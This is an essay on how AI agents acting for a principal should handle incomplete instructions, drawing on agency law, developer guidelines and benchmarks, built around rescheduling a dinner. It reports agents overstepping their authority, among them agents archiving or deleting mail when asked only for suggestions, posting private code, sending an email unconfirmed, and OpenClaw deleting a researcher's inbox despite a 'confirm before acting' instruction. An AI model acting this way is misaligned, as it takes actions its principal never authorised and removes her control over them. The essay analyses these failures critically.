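# What an AI agent must know about its principal before acting on their behalf

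## Delegation and what an instruction leaves out

To delegate is to give someone else a task to do in one's place. Managers delegate scheduling to assistants, investors delegate trades to brokers, and people now delegate to AI systems that can read a calendar, send a message or pay for a booking. The delegate works from an instruction, which nearly always leaves out most of what the person giving it cares about. How well the task goes therefore depends on what the delegate knows about that person, and on whether the delegate notices when it doesn't know enough.

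The term "principal" comes from the law and economics of agency and means the person on whose behalf someone acts. An agent is an AI system that takes actions in the world for a principal, such as sending messages or buying things. Developers sometimes use "principal" more widely. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists three types: Anthropic itself, the businesses and developers who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. A personal agent may answer to all three, but it is the user's affairs that it handles, so "principal" without qualification here means the user.

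An action is consequential if it is hard to reverse, affects other people, or binds the principal. For example, an email to a colleague becomes consequential only when the agent sends it.

Personal context is the facts about a principal that an instruction leaves out but that can change which action is best. A fact belongs if changing it, while keeping the instruction the same, would change the best action. A principal's shellfish allergy is personal context for choosing a restaurant but not for renewing a parking permit.

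*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents built on large language models, formalizes a similar idea. An ordinary agent follows a policy π(a | s, h), which gives the probability of each action a when the environment is in state s and the agent's internal state is h. A personalized agent follows π(a | s, h, p), where p is the preferences of a particular user, so the right outcome of the same task can differ from one user to another. The agent can only estimate p from what the user has said and done, but the user judges the result by their actual preferences. Personal context is somewhat wider than p because it also includes facts that aren't preferences. For example, if a dinner guest is the principal's landlord, that can change what her agent ought to do.

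These questions became practical in autumn 2026, when Meta released Muse and OpenAI released dots, personal agents that are always on. With a chatbot, a missing fact usually does little harm, because the person reads the answer and corrects it before anything happens. An always-on agent can act while its principal isn't watching. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. They rank it by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer at the highest. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, since developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each step. Each higher level, however, gives the user fewer chances to supply a missing fact in passing.

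### Dinner on Thursday

A principal writes to her agent: "Thursday got busy. Sort out dinner." Her calendar for Thursday shows a work call at 6:30 and dinner with Sam at 7:00. It does not show how long the call will last, who Sam is, where the dinner is, or which of the two she arranged first.

Even the verb is open. "Sort out dinner" probably refers to the clash, but a person with no time to cook could write the same words and mean that she wants food. If Sam is coming to her home, she could mean both. The agent has at least these actions open to it:

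| Action | What it takes the instruction to mean | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Sam to start later on Thursday | Keep the evening, change the hour | Sam, and the restaurant if there is a booking |
| Ask Sam for another day | Keep the dinner, free the evening | Sam, and the restaurant |
| Cancel, with no new date | Get the dinner off the calendar | Sam, and the restaurant |
| Ask to move the work call | The call should give way | Her colleagues or clients |
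| Warn Sam that she may be late | Keep both and manage the overlap | Sam |
| Order food for delivery | The trouble is the meal | A shop, and her bank account |
| Draft a message to Sam and leave it unsent | She wants help but will decide herself | Only her |
| Ask her which she wants | The instruction is too thin to act on | Only her |
| Do nothing yet | It can wait | Nobody, until Thursday evening |

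Most of these options have significant consequences. Sam will have read a message before anyone can take it back, and a proposal of Friday commits the principal once Sam accepts. Drafting and asking have smaller effects, though they take up the attention of someone who has just said she is busy. Waiting is harmless only until 7:00, when Sam will be alone at a table. As Askell and colleagues write, unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe".

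In Anthropic's terms, Sam is a non-principal. The agent does not take orders from Sam or represent Sam's side, but it should still be honest and considerate in whatever it sends.

The right row depends on facts about her relationships, habits, commitments and norms that neither the message nor the calendar contains. If Sam is a client in town for one night, postponing is close to canceling. If Sam is her brother and she is late for him every week, a short warning may be all that anyone expects. Knowing what to write is also separate from having her permission to write to Sam at all.

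### Why a longer instruction would not settle it

She could have written more, but each added sentence settles some cases and uncovers others. "Ask Sam to make it 8:00" would have ruled out most of the table while raising new questions about what to do if Sam can only manage 7:30, if the restaurant has nothing at 8:00, or if the call moves before Sam replies.

Economists know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation. Nobody writes one, because the parties cannot foresee every situation, spelling out the unlikely ones costs more than it is worth, and a court could not verify some of what the parties care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2018) argues that the objectives people give to AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. It discusses a robot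 that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the robot goes straight through it. A human worker on the same terms walks around the vase, because the worker understands that the employer does not want things broken, even though nobody wrote that down. According to the paper, contracts between people work as well as they do because law and shared custom supply the missing terms, and an AI system needs some equivalent source.

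OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for its own models, included an example similar to the vase. In that edition, which the company has since replaced, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The instruction is fine by the standards of ordinary speech, and an office junior would have understood that it didn't mean deleting everything.

Instructions for small personal errands also leave things out because they are only worth giving if they are short. Writing a message that covered everything that might happen on Thursday would take the principal longer than texting Sam herself. She may also not have decided whether to move the call or the dinner, in which case no wording of the instruction could have conveyed a preference.

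Human assistants fill such gaps from shared background. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline's customer service system that is instructed not to discuss current weather. The rule looks odd, even obstructive, out of context. A new employee given the same rule by a manager would guess that the airline does not want to seem to give authoritative advice about delays, and would politely decline to discuss the weather. They write that Claude should give the airline the same benefit of the doubt.

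The example works for a new employee because the background it needs is general. Anyone who has waited for a flight has it, and a language model has absorbed much of it from its training text. The example carries over only partly to the dinner message, which needs background specific to the principal. An assistant who has worked for her for five years knows who Sam is, but a bright temp on the first morning doesn't, and neither does a model that is new to her. Better reasoning helps with the vase and the desktop, but it can't identify Sam from a calendar entry. A capable agent with access to her mail could search it to find out.

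OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that its assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. The company gives this as one reason for having written policies, but concedes that they have the same weakness because they cannot anticipate every case. It also expects ambiguity to cause more harm as models become more capable and act more on their own, and the always-on agents are a fair test of that expectation.

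### What developers ask their models to infer

Both companies publish documents describing how their models should read a request, and both ask for a good deal more than literal obedience.

In Anthropic's guidance for Claude, Askell and colleagues list five things it should attend to. Immediate desires are the specific outcomes a person is asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally." Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several options, while someone who asks for help making an essay flow better does not want its content rewritten. Final goals are the motives behind the request. A programmer who reports one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. Background desiderata are unstated standards, such as staying in the same programming language, that a person might not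 mention even when describing their goals. Autonomy is the user's right to decide matters within their own life and purview. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can say so but should then try to fix it that way. Wellbeing means giving weight to the user's long-term flourishing. If a user says that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

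The list applies fairly easily to the Thursday example. Her immediate desire is for the clash to go away. Her final goal could be to take the call without hurting Sam or to escape an evening she never wanted, and each would need a very different message. Background desiderata would include the tone she uses with Sam and whether Sam should learn that work came first. Respecting her autonomy means letting her decide whether Sam or the call matters more. Wellbeing is harder to apply, because an agent that notices she has canceled on friends three times this month may have found something important or may be meddling.

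A stranger can guess what an instruction leaves out more reliably for some tasks than for others. Most of Anthropic's examples come from coding and writing, where nearly everyone wants the same things, such as working programs and no sudden switch of language. A model can fill those gaps from general knowledge and be right almost every time. It has no comparable default for whether a person would rather be late for Sam or postpone. Askell and colleagues say Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid piling up assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and ask when the ambiguity is genuine. For a personal errand, much of the difficulty is deciding whether the ambiguity is genuine.

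OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI ties the change to models that take more consequential actions. It writes that these models must understand people's intentions well enough to use judgment where instructions leave something out, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach," which it describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them." A new subsection covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what a person wants.

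*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's line-by-line comparison of the old and new texts, quotes a passage that warns against two opposite failures. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its user did not foresee. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the user's. To avoid both, OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations and let the user reflect. For example, the model can point out that the user might later regret an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

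That is a sound rule for the angry email, where the user has said what she wants and the model suspects she will change her mind. It helps less with Thursday's dinner, because the principal has left the agent to choose between 8:00 and Friday. The agent must either predict which she would pick or ask her. Mowshowitz reports that under the Spec, the model should respond to ambiguous requests by covering all the bases if it can, and otherwise seek clarification or offer safer alternatives. Covering the bases works for synonyms of "happy," but an agent can't both keep a dinner and postpone it.

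OpenAI's guidance on side effects fits the case better. In the March post, OpenAI says the model has to balance getting the task done quickly and well against minimizing irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the objective, reducing bad surprises and favoring steps that can be undone. On Thursday, these considerations are a reason to leave an unsent draft rather than send a cancellation, but the model can learn little from them about whether she would find the draft helpful or one more thing to deal with.

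Both documents describe intended behavior. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behavior might not always match their text. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's revision have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The dinner message is a difficult case because two sensible people who read it alongside the same calendar could choose different rows of the table, and either could be right, depending on who Sam is.

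## Permission and information as separate requirements

An agent that hesitates to write to Sam may lack a fact, such as who Sam is or whether the restaurant takes bookings at 8:00. It may instead know all of that but lack authority, meaning the permission a principal has given an agent to take certain actions, because its principal has never let it send messages in her name. "Is Sam your brother or the client?" is a request for a fact, while "Shall I write to Sam?" is a request for permission. She can answer either question and leave the other open. She might say "yes, write to him" to an agent that doesn't know what to propose, or explain who Sam is without wanting the agent to contact him.

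Developers have to address missing information and missing permission in different ways. Access to her mail and a longer record of past dinners give the agent facts, but not permission to act. Even an agent with ten years of her mail still needs permission, though it is easy to assume otherwise.

### What the law counts as permission

Courts have long dealt with this problem for human agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) is the main American statement of the rules, and judges cite it although it isn't a statute. Its definition of agency covers one person acting for another, so an AI system doesn't fit it as written. The rules are still useful here because they carefully describe what it takes to have permission.

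Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when it acts, it reasonably believes the principal wants it to act that way, based on the principal's "manifestations" to it. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* explains that the principal must say or do something that leads the agent to that reasonable belief.

The agent's belief about what the principal wants does not have to be true. If she types "Friday" when she means Thursday, an agent that reasonably takes her at her word has authority to book Friday. However, the belief must rest on something she conveyed to the agent, so a good hunch is not enough. The agent must also believe that she wants it to act, because she may want dinner moved to 8:00 but want to tell Sam herself.

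Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives." Lawyers call the authority that the principal spells out express authority, and the rest implied authority. For example, a driver who agrees to take a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf, even if nobody mentioned it. Lumen Learning, another teaching text, explains that the rule is practical, because describing an agent's duties would take too much effort if all authority had to be express. The same difficulty keeps people from writing complete contracts.

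How far implied authority reaches depends on the job. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports a case in which homeowners hired roofers, who opened packages of shingles with the maker's terms, including an arbitration clause, printed on the wrapping. The court held the homeowners to those terms because accepting them was incidental to buying and installing shingles. By contrast, Open Casebook describes a case in which a lawyer hired for tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital's admission form, and the court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it. By analogy with the roofers, an agent buying a blender can probably accept the terms that come with the purchase, but an agent looking up a hospital's opening hours probably lacks the authority to accept similar terms.

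### Why knowing a wish is not permission to act on it

These rules support an argument that information, however good, does not amount to permission:

1. An agent has authority to take an action only if it reasonably believes that the principal wishes it to do so, and that belief rests on what the principal has conveyed to it.
2. A wish that the principal has not conveyed to the agent, by words or conduct, therefore gives it no authority.
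3. An agent can learn of such a wish in other ways, such as from her letters to somebody else or from what similar people usually want.
4. So an agent can know what its principal wishes and have no authority to act on it.
5. An agent has a duty to act only within its authority, which is section 8.09 of the Restatement.
6. So knowing the principal's wish is not enough to make acting on it right.

Case law directly supports the claim that a principal's wish gives an agent no authority unless the principal conveys it. In *Forgeron Inc. v. Hansen*, a California dispute over a plumbing subcontract, the judge, Mussell (1957), cited this rule. As the legal research company Alexi quotes the opinion, a principal's willingness and an agent's belief in it do not create authority, because "there must be a manifestation by conduct originating from the principal."

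Permission arguably matters morally as well as legally, even when the principal would be glad of the action, because the decision belongs to her. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an authorized delegate as the means by which a principal exercises an entitlement she already holds. The delegate has no separate entitlement. The paper uses this point to defend agents' access to websites, but it applies here too. Moving Thursday's dinner is up to the principal, and knowing how she would decide doesn't entitle an agent to decide for her, just as knowing how a neighbor will vote doesn't entitle you to fill in their ballot.

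### An agent that predicts perfectly

The hardest case for the argument is an agent that is never wrong about its principal. Suppose she uses it only to file receipts and lets it read her calendar and mail for that purpose. It correctly predicts that she would want Thursday's dinner with Sam to be at 8:00, that she would say yes if it offered to arrange this, and that she will be pleased when she finds out. Nobody has asked it to do anything about dinner, but it writes to Sam anyway, and Sam agrees.

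The agent had no authority under section 2.01, but it is harder to say what the principal has lost. She can't tell a perfect predictor from an overconfident one, so she would be unwise to let any agent act on its forecasts alone. That is probably the most important consideration with real agents, but it doesn't apply here because the forecasts in this example are right by assumption.

The principal still did not make the decision herself. Under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, a forecast of a decision does not count as one, even if the forecast is certain. The agent messaged Sam in her name and changed her evening, and she learned of both afterward. For a dinner this is a small loss, and some people would not count it as a loss at all. The loss would be much larger if the agent sent her letter of resignation, even on the day she would have sent it herself.

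The missing permission could be easy to give. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) argues that an assistant that acts without waiting for a request needs a standing mandate that its principal can revoke. "Move my dinners when they clash with work" would be enough for Thursday. The more accurately the agent predicts what she wants, the broader the mandate she can sensibly give, but she still has to give it.

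### The reply from implied authority and presumed consent

Someone defending an agent that acts without being asked could reply that permission is seldom explicit and that the law doesn't require it to be. Under Section 2.02, an agent should interpret the principal's words by any meaning it knows she gives them. Otherwise, it should interpret them as a reasonable person in its position would, given the circumstances it knows about. According to Lumen Learning, the law implies authority from factors that include the agent's knowledge of relevant facts, the parties' relationship and the customs of the business.

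On this view, personal context can enlarge authority. Suppose the principal says "sort out dinner," and the agent knows that she meant "ask them to start later" the last six times she said this. That agent has a much stronger claim to be authorized to write to Sam than one installed that morning. If she has watched it move dinners all year and thanked it each time, her conduct is arguably a manifestation too.

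The reply is right that facts and permissions interact. A new fact can extend a permission or end it, but it can't create one she hasn't given. In each of these examples, the facts help to interpret something she conveyed. She conveyed nothing about dinner to the agent that files her receipts, so even perfect predictions of what she wants don't give it permission to arrange one. Under section 3.09, authority ends when circumstances should reasonably lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. If the agent learns at noon that Sam is in the hospital, that morning's instruction to ask for 8:00 no longer holds.

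Presumed consent goes further and requires no manifestation of consent. Doctors treat an unconscious patient on the assumption that the patient would agree, and a neighbor may shut your car window when it starts to rain. These cases are persuasive because nobody can reach the person in time, waiting would do damage, and almost anyone would say yes. An agent that can text its principal is rarely in that position. Asking takes up her attention, and an agent that asked about everything would be useless, but it can still ask. It also can't presume that she would agree to move Thursday's dinner, since sensible people could prefer different rows of the table.

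### Whether models tell the two apart

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how AI models handle the distinction between permission and information. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times, and three computer science students labeled the scenarios for comparison.

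The core of the test is 48 matched pairs of scenarios, twelve for each of four features. The two scenarios in a pair are meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, for example, the same calendar change is proposed after the user asks to move a meeting to 3 PM and after the user asks only for a report on tomorrow's conflicts.

| What changes within the pair | Change in how often models chose to act, in percentage points |
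|---|---|
| Scope: the user asked for something narrower | Down 78.3 to 100 |
| Reversibility: nobody can undo the action | Down 16.7 to 63.3 |
| Stakes: a mistake would cost more | Down 0 to 65.0 |
| Visibility: other people will see the result | Between down 16.7 and up 1.7 |

The models almost never took an action the user had not asked for. When the action was out of scope, the share of the students' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and most of the students still favored acting in eight of the twelve out-of-scope scenarios. For these three students, as Pochampally puts it, scope was a judgment call. They may have inferred permission by assuming that someone who wants to hear about conflicts also wants them resolved, but a principal who wrote "tell me what you find" could fairly object. The students were also a small, unrepresentative group, and they agreed only moderately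 with one another. They agreed more on whether an agent should hold back than on whether it lacked permission, lacked a fact or should refuse, so they evidently found the distinction difficult too.

Visibility had almost no effect, which is more worrying because actions that other people see are often consequential. But this result comes from only three families of scenarios. The figures for stakes and reversibility are even less reliable, because 13 of those 24 pairs changed something besides the intended feature. Without those 13 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes fell from 41.7 points to 12.0, while Claude Opus 4.8's rose to 100.

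A model's cautious judgment of a proposed action is also weak evidence that it will act cautiously. Pochampally gave the models 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, without showing them a proposed action. Every model asked the user less often than it had chosen to when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but ended only 4.2% of the tasks with a question, although a way to ask was always available. The tasks never mentioned permission and required the models to construct the action themselves, so the experiment can't identify what caused the drop.

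The follow-up to those questions shows why it helps to separate facts from permission. Whenever a model ended a task with a question, the experimenter replied, "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models then acted in 117 of the 120 cases where they had only asked for permission. Another 107 questions offered an alternative, raised the timing, or asked for both permission and information. After the same reply, the models acted on only a third of the timing questions and three quarters of the mixed ones. If an agent asks "Shall I move dinner, and would 8:00 or 8:30 be better?", a yes lets it move the dinner but doesn't tell it which time to choose.

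When a written policy determined what was permitted, the three models that Pochampally tested applied it almost perfectly, with balanced accuracy of 97.3% to 100%. They had trouble working out what a vague instruction permits.

### Regret over an email that was good

Students in an earlier experiment cared a great deal about what other people would see. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can handle files, send messages and execute commands. The tasks included finding a payment deadline, comparing internships and emailing a professor. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

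The email task was the exception, with trust in the agent averaging 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. Students' desire for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and no more than 2.85 for any other task. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the message without checking with them, although most thought the message itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without approval.

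Higher stakes alone don't explain the reaction. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had the highest stakes of any task, yet it produced ordinary levels of trust, presumably because students could look at the answer before acting on it. Unlike that task, the email was irreversible and reached someone else, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of these two differences.

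It is less clear that the agent exceeded its authority. The task was to draft and send an email, and one student admitted having told OpenClaw to send it, which looks like express authority under the test in section 2.01. The student still wanted the agent to pause first, "because I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." This objection concerns the information in the email rather than permission to send it. A preview would have let the student approve the email and add a missing fact, but a design that treats confirmation only as a permission check would lose the second benefit.

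### How often agents exceed their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly studies agents that overstep. It begins with Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes its suggestions but has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. Emily checks and finds that nothing important is gone. A benchmark that measures only damage would pass this agent, even though she had asked only for suggestions.

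The AuthorizationBench benchmark has 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions fall outside the principal's authority. The software environment doesn't block those actions, so the agent has to refrain from them. In one task, the principal wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts sensitive code there from the principal's account.

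Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Among runs that completed the task, the rate was still 19.1%, so competence didn't help much. The rate was also almost the same with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%), which suggests that too little thought about the instruction was not the main reason agents overstepped.

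In paired tasks, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures from the instruction or the surroundings (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%). They overstepped at similar rates whether the forbidden action would do direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%). Developers may have trained these models more thoroughly to avoid harm than to stay within what someone asked for.

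Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what the user authorized. They based the tasks on known failures and designed each one to pressure the agent to overstep, so the rate for ordinary tasks could be much lower. They may also have undercounted, because they checked only for forbidden actions they had listed in advance.

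Agents that consulted the principal before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that did not. The gap remained after adjustment for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This is still a correlation, because agents were not randomly assigned to ask. An obvious boundary in a task might prompt the agent to ask and also make it easier to stay in scope. Asking could plausibly reduce overstepping, since the simulated principal refused any out-of-scope proposal the agent made. An experiment that removed the option to ask from half of the runs would give a better estimate of the effect.

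### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research for Meta's superintelligence effort, told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete her inbox (Fortune, 2026). According to *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026), she lost more than 200 emails. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on (post reproduced in IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

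According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same workflow had run well for weeks on a test inbox, and Yue had come to trust it. Her real inbox was much larger. The likely cause, according to Yue in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, is context compaction. When a long session reaches the limit of what a model can process at once, the software compresses the earlier part. Her instruction to confirm seems to have been lost in that compression. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand, but said she had not worked out whether she had missed one.

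Preventing this did not require knowing Yue's preferences any better. She had stated the limit in three words, and the agent apparently no longer had them. A limit on authority is therefore also information that an agent has to retain. That may be why the near-perfect rule-following in DelegationBench is only partly reassuring. Those models had a short written policy in front of them, while Yue's instruction had to last through a long session with a full inbox. Such a rule would be safer outside the model, in software that blocks every deletion until she confirms it.

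## Relationships, habits, commitments and norms

Software that blocked every deletion would have protected Yue's inbox, but an agent needs facts to know who Sam is. A principal's mail, messages and calendar contain far more facts than any one task can use.

Only facts that can change the best action count as personal context, but an agent often has to judge whether a fact matters before it knows the fact. It can treat an unknown fact as relevant if some plausible answer would change which action is best, given what it knows so far. For Thursday's dinner, Sam's travel plans are relevant because proposing Friday might be best if he lives nearby, but not if he flies home on Friday morning. His shoe size is irrelevant because no shoe size favors one message over another.

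The test needs the word "plausible" because nearly everything would pass without it. Sam could have lost his hearing last week, which would rule out a phone call, but an agent that checked every such possibility would never call the restaurant.

An agent can also go wrong by testing one at a time whether its assumptions matter. Say it assumes that Sam flies home on Friday morning and that the principal is busy on Friday evening. If only one of these assumptions is wrong, Friday evening still won't work, so neither seems to matter. If both are wrong, Friday evening could be the best choice. Such pairs are common in scheduling, because a proposed time works only if everyone is free.

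A fact can pass the test and still be unimportant. Whether Sam prefers 8:00 or 8:15 could change the best message, but a mistake would do almost no harm. How much must be at stake before an agent should stop and ask is a separate question about numerical thresholds. The test also doesn't determine what the agent should do with a relevant fact, which depends on the kind of fact.

### Four kinds of fact

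Researchers who build personalized agents usually sort facts about users differently. Xu and colleagues classify preferences by whether the user stated them or the agent inferred them, and by whether they concern how the user communicates and reasons or what the user cares about. Those categories help a developer decide how to collect a preference, but they don't help an agent recognize that a principal who usually cancels dinners and has promised not to cancel this one is bound only by the promise.

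A relationship is what two people are to each other, including their roles, their history and what each can expect of the other. A habit is a pattern in what the principal has done, whether or not she endorses it. A commitment is a promise, plan or obligation that binds her later choices. A norm is a shared rule about what is appropriate in a given relationship or setting.

| Kind of fact | What makes it true | How it bears on the choice | What ends it |
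|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Two people's roles and history | Sets the stakes and helps determine which norms apply | The people grow apart, or one changes role |
| Habit | What she has done before | Gives evidence of what she will do and may want | She starts acting differently |
| Commitment | A promise, plan or obligation | Takes some options off the table | She fulfills it, the other person releases her, or she drops a plan for good reason |
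| Norm | What people in a group expect of one another | Makes some ways of acting fitting and others rude | The group stops expecting it |

The same calendar entry can reflect a habit, a commitment or a norm. Suppose a principal has dinner with Sam on the first Thursday of every month. If she could stop without owing anyone an explanation, the dinners are only a habit. If Sam could fairly complain, she has a commitment to him. If her whole family would think less of her, a norm is involved as well. The agent can't tell which applies from the calendar alone, so it has to find out what would happen if she stopped.

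Habits are the easiest of the four to observe and also the easiest to misread. They are better evidence of what a principal will do than of what she would want done for her, because people often do things they wish they didn't. "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person," a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, gives a standard account of this. It distinguishes a first-order desire, which is a desire to do something, from a second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves you to act. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain the difference with two of Frankfurt's drug addicts, who both want to take the drug and also want not to. The unwilling addict wants the desire to abstain to be the one that moves him to act. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which desire does. An agent that saw only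 their purchases could not tell the two addicts apart.

A commitment settles a question in advance. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, writes that even partial plans settle practical questions about the future, then pose problems of means, filter the solutions and guide action. Once the principal has planned to see Sam at 7:00 on Thursday, she still has to choose a restaurant, but she can rule out anything else at that time without much thought. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarizes Bratman's view as holding that a person who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up. In 1988 Bratman and two colleagues proposed a similar design for artificial agents, in which the agent by default discards options that conflict with its current plans but still considers those important enough to reopen the question. A personal agent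 could treat its principal's plans the same way, instead of reconsidering her week whenever something slightly better turns up.

The principal can drop a plan on her own, but if she has promised Sam something, only he can release her. Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), explained the force of promises with the idea of an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. It excludes those reasons from the decision instead of outweighing them. In one of his examples, a father has promised his wife to make decisions about their son's education only by what is good for the son. A school's fees may upset the father's own plans, but he has promised not to let that count.

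On Raz's view, small reasons for breaking a promise, such as a long call, a headache, rain and a slow train, don't count, however many there are. One could reply that a promise is just a very heavy reason, in which case enough small reasons together would outweigh it.

Xu and colleagues' formula has the agent favor whatever is likely to satisfy its user most, so a promise could count only as one more influence on the user's satisfaction. Developers could instead have the agent first remove any option that would break a promise, which is closer to Raz's view. This filter is probably safer because the agent's estimates of the many small reasons it would otherwise weigh are rough, and a few errors in the same direction could add up to a broken promise.

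According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, a social norm exists when enough people know that a rule applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it, provided they expect enough others to follow it too (empirical expectations) and believe that enough others expect them to (normative expectations). For example, she wouldn't ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority, whereas she brushes her teeth whatever anyone else does.

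A group's rules can differ from member to member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden "for various members in different situations." For example, a family may expect the grandchildren to call but let their grandmother text.

Records of behavior are a particularly poor guide to norms that forbid something. As Bicchieri points out, observers usually don't see the forbidden behavior, and they can't tell whether a norm explains its absence unless they learn what people believe and expect. If a family never cancels by text, an agent that searches their texts will find no cancellations and could easily conclude that they always turn up.

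### The dinner, one fact at a time

In this example, the principal has given her agent permission to write to Sam and the restaurant, so the agent lacks only facts. It starts out knowing only what her message says and that her 6:30 call conflicts with dinner at 7:00.

The agent first learns that Sam is her brother and is in town for one night. Asking him for another day now means canceling, which is worse than it was because she may not see him again for months. But a brother will probably forgive a late start more readily than a client would. The best action is now to ask Sam to start at 8:00, or perhaps to find out whether the call can move.

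Next the agent learns that she usually cancels dinners when work runs late. An agent meant to do whatever she would most likely do might now cancel, and canceling may also be what she meant by "sort out dinner." But the agent should consider which dinners she canceled. If they were with friends across town, she could see those friends the following week, so the habit is weak evidence about dinner with a brother who leaves in the morning. An agent that had only these two facts would have good reason to be unsure and to ask her.

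Then the agent learns that she promised Sam not to cancel on him again. The word "again" suggests that she made the promise because she usually puts work first, so it would make no sense for the agent to use that habit as grounds for breaking it. In Raz's terms, the promise excludes a late work call as a reason to cancel. It does not exclude every reason, since Sam would hardly hold her to it if she were in the hospital. It also allows a later start, because she would still be having dinner with him. Moving dinner to Friday would break the promise, but only because Sam will have left by then, so the agent needs to know when his visit ends to work out what the promise covers. Asking him to move dinner to 8:00 is again the best action.

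Finally, the agent learns that her family changes plans by phone, not by text. This rules out the text it was about to send, though it doesn't affect whether to move the dinner. An agent with a synthetic voice could call Sam, but the family presumably cares about hearing from whoever is changing the plan. It would be better to check that the restaurant has a table at 8:00 and then suggest that the principal call Sam before 6:30. The call would take her two minutes, and the agent can do the rest.

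| What conflicts | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Her habit of canceling and her promise to Sam | The promise prevails, unless Sam has released her from it |
| Her promise to Sam and the work call | Whether the call can move or a colleague can take it; otherwise she has to choose |
| The family's phone norm and her busy day | Whether she has two minutes before 6:30, or decides that a text will do this once |

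The habit and the promise don't really conflict, because the habit is evidence about her and gives her no reason to cancel. The promise and the call are harder to reconcile, since both may be commitments and she made them to different people. It helps to know which she made first and what each person has given up because of it. For example, Sam may have planned his trip around this evening. But no general rule puts brothers ahead of clients, and the choice is hers. She may also break the family norm, because she is the one who will have to face an annoyed brother. The agent shouldn't make that decision for her just because texting is easiest.

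### Hard cases

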